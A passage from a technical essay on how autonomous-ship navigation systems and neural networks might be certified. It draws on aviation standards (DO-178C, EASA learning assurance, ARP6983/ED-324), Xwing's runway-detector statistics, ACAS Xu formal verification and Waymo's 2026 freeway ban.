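| Part of the simulator | What to compare it with | An error that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's motion | Stopping and turning trials, loaded and empty | The simulated ship stops 200 metres too soon |
| Sensors | Recordings with known vessels in view | Misses occur singly in the simulator but in long runs at sea |
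| Other ships | Recorded traffic in the intended waters | Every simulated ship follows COLREG |
| Frequencies | Counts of traffic, weather and light over a full year | Fishing fleets appear too rarely |

Simulated motion is the easiest part to check. The *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) combines a simulator with a scale-model vessel in a pool, and researchers have used it to test automatic docking on the physical model. Such a basin can reveal errors in how a simulated hull responds to its thrusters, but it doesn't reproduce low sun, radar clutter or fishing fleets. Simulated sensors are harder to check, and many studies avoid the difficulty by giving the planner perfect data, as the Japanese evaluation did.

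Showing by observation that *q* is below 2 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 15 million real encounters, all within the simulator's range. This still requires an enormous amount of data from sea, but it is more manageable because ordinary crewed ships can collect it. A thousand ships with cameras and radar recorders, under way half the time, would log 4.4 million hours a year and reach 15 million encounters in about seven years. Someone would still have to identify any encounters that the simulator could not have produced.

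### Examining the machine as a mariner

New officers qualify through training, time at sea and examinations, some of them in simulators. No state requires them to show 3,400 years without an accident. BMT (2023), a British maritime consultancy, proposes to assess autonomous ships in a similar way and sells a service for doing so. Its assessors test the navigation system in scenarios that match the ship's intended use, so a ship meant for the open ocean need not be tested in crowded inshore waters. The results determine the limits within which the ship may operate, and the owner can widen them after improvements and further tests.

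This is a sensible way to find out where a system is incompetent, and it bases the operating envelope on results instead of the designer's expectations, but it is weak evidence of a failure rate. Passing 100 randomly chosen scenarios without a dangerous mistake gives an upper bound of 3 percent per scenario. A human candidate's examination is no stronger statistically, but the examiner can assume a great deal about the candidate. Someone who recognises a fishing boat at noon will almost certainly recognise it at dusk or when it is painted another colour, but a neural network may not.

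Copying makes the difference larger, because a fault in a widely sold navigation system is present on every ship that carries it, while one officer's blind spot affects one ship at a time. But examiners can test a machine on a million slightly different versions of the examination, so they should set it many more exercises than they would set a person.

BMT considers the system safe enough if, whenever it fails to decide with due regard to good seamanship, the operator learns of the failure in ample time to intervene. A surveyor could test this for failures that trigger an alarm, but an examination could reveal silent failures only if the simulator reproduced the detector's misses.

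### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse, as Sataua (2026) reports in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. People have injury crashes often enough for a comparison over that distance to be meaningful. But at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours, less than half of what the rule of three requires for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

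On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

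The crash statistics and the ban do not contradict each other. An average over all miles reveals little about safety in a rare condition. Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. Suppose one mile in 10,000 was near a freeway closure. The record would contain 27,000 relevant miles, and even if the cars made no mistakes in them, the upper bound on the mistake rate would be one per 9,000 miles. Crash figures also exclude cars that drive into a closure without hitting anyone, so the regulator had to act on other evidence.

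Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and Waymo had gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. The department found that cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that because the software and the cars keep changing, data from old miles may not apply to today's vehicles. He also thinks that being somewhat safer than people will not be enough as the service expands, and that it has "gotta be magnitudes safer". Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles without a failure.

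### Why ships cannot soon match that exposure

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, while Japan has four certified autonomous ships. If each ship ran its autonomous system for 12 hours a day, the four would log about 17,500 hours a year and need some 1,700 years to reach 30 million hours. The 96 percent operating rate reported for one of them measures availability, so it does not shorten this time.

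An hour at sea also provides less information than an hour in a city. A robotaxi meets pedestrians and other cars all day, but a ship may cross open water for hours without having to avoid another vessel. A fleet could therefore report a long distance travelled after very little testing of its collision avoidance. Certifiers would do better to ask for the number of encounters, broken down by type, visibility and traffic.

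The MASS Code compares autonomous ships with conventional ones, which would require less data than a target of 10⁻⁷ only if serious collisions were more common. Suppose conventional ships on a certain route have one serious collision every 500 ship-years. An autonomous fleet would need 1,500 ship-years without a serious collision to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred ships would take 15 years to do that, and their software would have changed many times by then.

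Ships are also less alike than robotaxis. A company can put the same sensors and software on thousands of nearly identical cars and add up their miles. A ferry and a loaded container ship stop and turn differently, carry their cameras at different heights and meet different traffic. A certifier can therefore pool their hours only for the parts of the system that those differences do not affect. Owners who want evidence quickly would do best to start with several sister ships on one route, all running the same version of the system.

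## How aviation is trying to certify neural networks

As Butler and Finelli showed, testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical software. Regulators therefore mainly control how engineers develop this software, and require more work where a failure would do more harm. Nobody can apply this approach in full to a neural network. A joint committee of regulators, manufacturers and researchers began work on a new standard in 2019, but the standard was still a draft in early December 2026.

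### Where DO-178C stops working

Before anyone writes software, engineers list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and grade the consequences. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives illustrative figures for an aircraft that lands itself. A wrong pitch angle could be catastrophic, so the function that supplies it gets Level A and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per approach. Failing to detect the runway by camera is less serious because satellite and radio signals also guide the aircraft down, so camera detection gets Level C and a limit of 10⁻⁴.

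DO-178C then sets the software work required at each level. Its objectives for traceability and structural coverage do not suit neural networks, for the reasons given in the opening section. Durand and colleagues add that a network's weights come from its training data, so engineers would have to trace the data to the requirements as well. DO-178C has no objectives for training data.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a more practical gap in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers train a network on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it to run on a small onboard computer. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so tests of the original do not fully cover the version used in flight.

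At Level D, where a failure has only minor effects, an applicant can deal with these gaps case by case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can in principle check its recommendations against the algorithm's, but they have no such reference for a runway detector.

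### The European proposals and their status

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a method called learning assurance. It aims to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting component performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets out objectives for applicants, but EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance.

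SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing the industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Their first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

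In November 2025, EASA also proposed rules on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). The rules are a response to the EU AI Act, which takes effect in aviation through aviation law, much as it does for ships through the Marine Equipment Directive. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

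| Document | Latest status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning with fixed weights, up to Level C |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, awaiting EASA's responses in September 2026 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them |
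| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

In supervised learning, developers train a network on examples with correct answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained this way before entering service, and none at Levels A or B, the two strictest. A network does not qualify for a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. SAE International and EUROCAE have set the same limit, so an applicant cannot use their standard if the hazard analysis results in a level stricter than C.

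EASA classifies autonomy separately from criticality. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels of autonomy. The ship examples below are approximate equivalents.

| AI level | Role of the system | Possible ship example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded images for engineers |
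| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | A detector that draws boxes for the officer on watch |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Japan's certified ships, with the crew monitoring |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A ship with an empty bridge that alerts an operator ashore |

EASA added Level 3 to its concept paper only in Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026. EASA (2026) notes that at Level 3 the person responsible may be remote or not present at all, the case that interests many developers of autonomous ships.

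Aviation guidance still barely covers language models. Issue 02 classed them as hybrid AI and left them to later editions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that the new edition includes them. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, but only within strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 would exclude most current language models because developers usually refine them by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left to a second issue.

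### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. A 2020 project by EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W. The runway detector that Durand and colleagues describe shows what the steps involve. Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, built the detector using its own version of the process, with similar main stages.

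The developer first defines the operating domain, a list of the conditions in which the network will be used and how often each will occur. For the runway detector, these include location, weather, time of day and type of runway. The blog post on Proposed Issue 03 reports that EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an answer to a requirement can at least show that the aircraft was within the declared conditions, although the network can still be wrong in those conditions, so the substitute is limited.

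EASA also expects developers to define how complete, accurate and well labelled their data must be, and then to check that the data meet those requirements (objectives DM-07 and DM-08). Xwing had 35,997 images, of which 5,000 were synthetic. It kept 3,488 real images from nine flights as a certification set that the developers never saw. It never split images from the same landing between this set and the rest, so that nearly identical video frames would not appear in both the training and test data. Xwing also deliberately trained the network on all 65 airports where its cargo airline operated, which Durand and colleagues call "healthy" overfitting.

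During training, Xwing recorded the data, software versions, starting weights and random seeds so that it could repeat the process exactly. Durand and colleagues think a certifier needs only the finished model and the certification set, because the tests evaluate the result of training. EASA expects documentation of the whole process, from raw data to the deployed model. EASA has the better case, since without a record of the training data a certifier cannot confirm that the model wasn't trained on the test images.

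Developers then verify the trained model on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05) and estimate how much worse it could perform in service than in the tests (LM-04). A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives one such limit. For *n* independent test images and 95 percent confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 3,488 images, the last term is 0.021, so the true error rate could be about two percentage points higher than the measured one. That margin is about 200 times the target of 10⁻⁴. The calculation also assumes that the images come from the same mix of conditions as real flights and that they are independent, which images from the same landing are not.

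Finally, developers verify the network on the hardware that will fly. They have to document how they converted the network from the training computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse (LM-06). Xwing calculates its final performance figures on the converted model and checks speed and timing by conventional methods. If the onboard computer later changes, EASA expects the developer to analyze which objectives it must meet again.

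### What the landing example can guarantee

Xwing's final step is to estimate the detector's probability of failure. Let *x* be a set of conditions, here the angle of descent and the distance from the runway. Let *p*(*x*) describe how likely those conditions are, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the detector fails there and 0 if it succeeds. Then:

*P*(failure) = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

A program tests selected conditions in simulation and fits a statistical model that predicts *f* for untested conditions, much like the Gaussian-process search used for ship encounters. It then weights the predicted failures by how often the conditions are expected to occur. In the published example, the result was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. This figure does not fairly measure the detector's performance, because Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped the search after 33 rounds to show what an applicant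 could do after missing the target. One remedy they suggest is using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

The calculation gives an estimate, not a proof, and depends on a realistic simulator, an accurate statistical model of the failures and the right *p*. Durand and colleagues assume a distribution of distances in which only about 18 percent of the weight lies beyond two miles, but an aircraft flying the last four miles at constant speed spends half its time beyond two miles. If all the failures were spread evenly over the outer two miles, counting each mile equally would almost triple the estimate for the same network and simulator.

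The limit also applies to a whole approach, but the integral gives the chance of failure at one randomly chosen point. The nine test flights averaged almost 390 images each. Xwing's conventional tracking software could probably compensate for an isolated miss, but it might not if the detector missed the runway for half a minute.

#### When real flights differ from the sample

The assumed angles of descent follow a bell curve with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.3°. Suppose the detector fails only above 4.2°, four standard deviations above the mean. It should then fail about 3.2 times in 100,000, which is within the limit. If the airline adds airports with steeper approaches and the mean rises to 3.3°, the same network should fail 1.35 times in 1,000, more than 13 times the limit.

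Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and real distributions give to any set of conditions. In the worst case:

real failure probability = estimated failure probability + *d*

With an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the applicant can guarantee the limit only if *d* is no more than 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. A few thousand images cannot confirm a match that close. Engineers can monitor the angle of descent in service and notice when it shifts, but they are less likely to notice a change in something they never listed, such as a new style of runway marking.

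Flight records would be a useful check on the estimate. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 approaches without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Xwing's airline was making more than 400 flights a week in 2023, so it could have recorded that many approaches in about 75 weeks. Even with no failures, the nine certification flights, counted as one approach each, could support only an upper limit of about 28 percent on the failure rate.

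### The networks that engineers could verify by proof

Formal proof has worked for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

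Because the inputs have exact meanings, engineers could write exact requirements. For example, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within a certain range and flying towards the drone. The table also provides a reference answer for each encounter it contains, which a camera system lacks.

The proofs rely on a simple feature of the networks. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), so it is either off or passes *z* on unchanged. Take a toy network that scores the need to turn as *s* = 3 − max(0, *r* − 1), where *r* is the distance in miles. To prove that *s* is at least 2 whenever *r* is between 0 and 2, a program checks two cases:

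1. If *r* ≤ 1, the neuron is off and *s* = 3.
2. If *r* is between 1 and 2, the neuron is on and *s* = 4 − *r*, which is at least 2.

Two checks cover infinitely many distances. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out large groups of combinations at once instead of checking each one. Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, proved the "directly ahead" requirement for nearly all the networks, along with several others. It ran out of time on a few requirements and found inputs that broke some others, which show engineers exactly where a network goes wrong.

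These proofs cover only the written requirements. They do not show that the original table gives good advice or that the sensors report the other aircraft's true position.

Durand and colleagues concluded in 2023 that formal verifiers were too slow and supported too few kinds of network for real aerospace models. Verifiers have since improved, and some can handle much larger networks, mostly to prove local robustness. For images, many methods consider small changes to individual pixels. These can represent sensor noise but not a change in brightness or scale, which alters pixels across the whole image together. Methods that cover brightness or scale may need a full mathematical model of how the camera forms its image.

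A language model meets none of the conditions that made ACAS Xu a good candidate:

| | ACAS Xu network | Runway detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Five numbers | A camera image | Text of varying length |
| Size | About 13,000 weights | Tens of millions of weights | Often billions of weights or more |
| Reference answer | A calculated table | Labels on sample images | None for most requests |
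| Requirement that engineers can state exactly | Never advise "clear" in a defined encounter | The answer stays the same under slight noise | The answer has a permitted format |

Faster verifiers would help with larger models, but they would not supply the missing requirement. An engineer can define every encounter in which another aircraft is between one and two miles away, but nobody has a comparable definition of every radio message that means "I will pass astern of you". A small change to the input is harder to define for language than for numbers, because two messages can differ by one word and mean the opposite, or share no words and mean the same.

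### NASA's recommendations on evidence

Since most networks cannot have a complete proof, certifiers need to combine several kinds of evidence. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, compiled a list for NASA to inform the FAA and the industry. Like the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324, it concentrates on networks with fixed weights, trained by supervised learning. The evidence covers:

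- requirements, safety constraints and the intended operating environment
- the choice of algorithm and the design and complexity of the model
- performance during development, after training, and after conversion to executable form
- the conversion itself
- integration into the component and then the aircraft
- verification and validation of all these items

The data must also be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a development record together with a verifiable statement about it. For example, a folder of training images would count as evidence only if it came with such a statement, such as that 20 percent of the images show dusk.

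For the component, they distinguish between performing its function correctly and not contributing to a dangerous failure of the aircraft. A runway detector with an excellent average score could meet the first requirement but not the second if it occasionally reported a taxiway as the runway with high confidence.

Agogino and colleagues do not yet say how much evidence each level of criticality requires, and leave this to a later revision. SAE International and EUROCAE rely on performance thresholds and vary their objectives with the effect on safety. A threshold is easier to audit than a general demand for robustness, but as the landing example shows, the result can depend strongly on the assumed conditions. Applicants should have to justify those conditions as carefully as the score.

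### What ships could borrow

Maritime certifiers could adopt many of aviation's data practices now. Bureau Veritas already asks for many of the same documents in its guidance. Xwing goes further by keeping a certification set away from the developers and separating images by landing. Testing the converted network on the ship's own computer would cost little compared with a sea trial.

Deliberately training a detector on known places would suit a ferry on a fixed route. The developers could photograph both harbours in every season, so that few backgrounds would be unfamiliar. This would help less with detecting other vessels, because a visiting yacht can look unlike any vessel in the training data. Runways don't move, so a list of 65 airports covers far more of a runway detector's task than a list of harbours would for a detector on a ship.

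The statistical evidence is harder to transfer to ships because they are built in smaller numbers. An aviation regulator approves a design once, and each aircraft built to that design can get its own certificate. Xwing's airline had 35 aircraft of one model, which could all have carried the same camera in the same position. Shipyards often build merchant ships as one-offs or in short series, and classification societies survey each ship. Equipment makers can get type approval for some products, so a society could approve a detector once and repeat only the tests that depend on the ship, such as those affected by camera height and the ship's roll.

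Aviation's limit on how critical a neural network's function can be is probably the most important lesson for ships. A detector whose failure could cause a fatal collision would probably fall under Level A or B, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard would allow a neural network at those levels. The MASS Code has no such limit. A shipowner could reduce the network's criticality by adding an independent safeguard, an approach ASTM F3269 sets out for aircraft.

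Aviation is also stricter than shipping about which applications come first. The FAA prefers to start with simple, low-risk functions, and chose altitude advice for its early trial. Maritime developers have moved more quickly to systems that steer the ship, although a crew still supervises the ones Japan has certified. The maritime equivalent of altitude advice might be a detector that points out vessels to an officer who is already keeping a full lookout. It would collect records of its misses in real traffic without anyone relying on it.

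Maritime rules are less mature than aviation's, which gives IMO some freedom. Work on the mandatory MASS Code should begin in 2028. If EUROCAE keeps to its schedule, the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 and its use cases should be available by then. IMO could refer to the standard's parts on data and model verification instead of leaving each Administration to write its own requirements. The standard would need maritime definitions of severity and operating conditions. Its first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, which matter a great deal on a ship supervised from shore.
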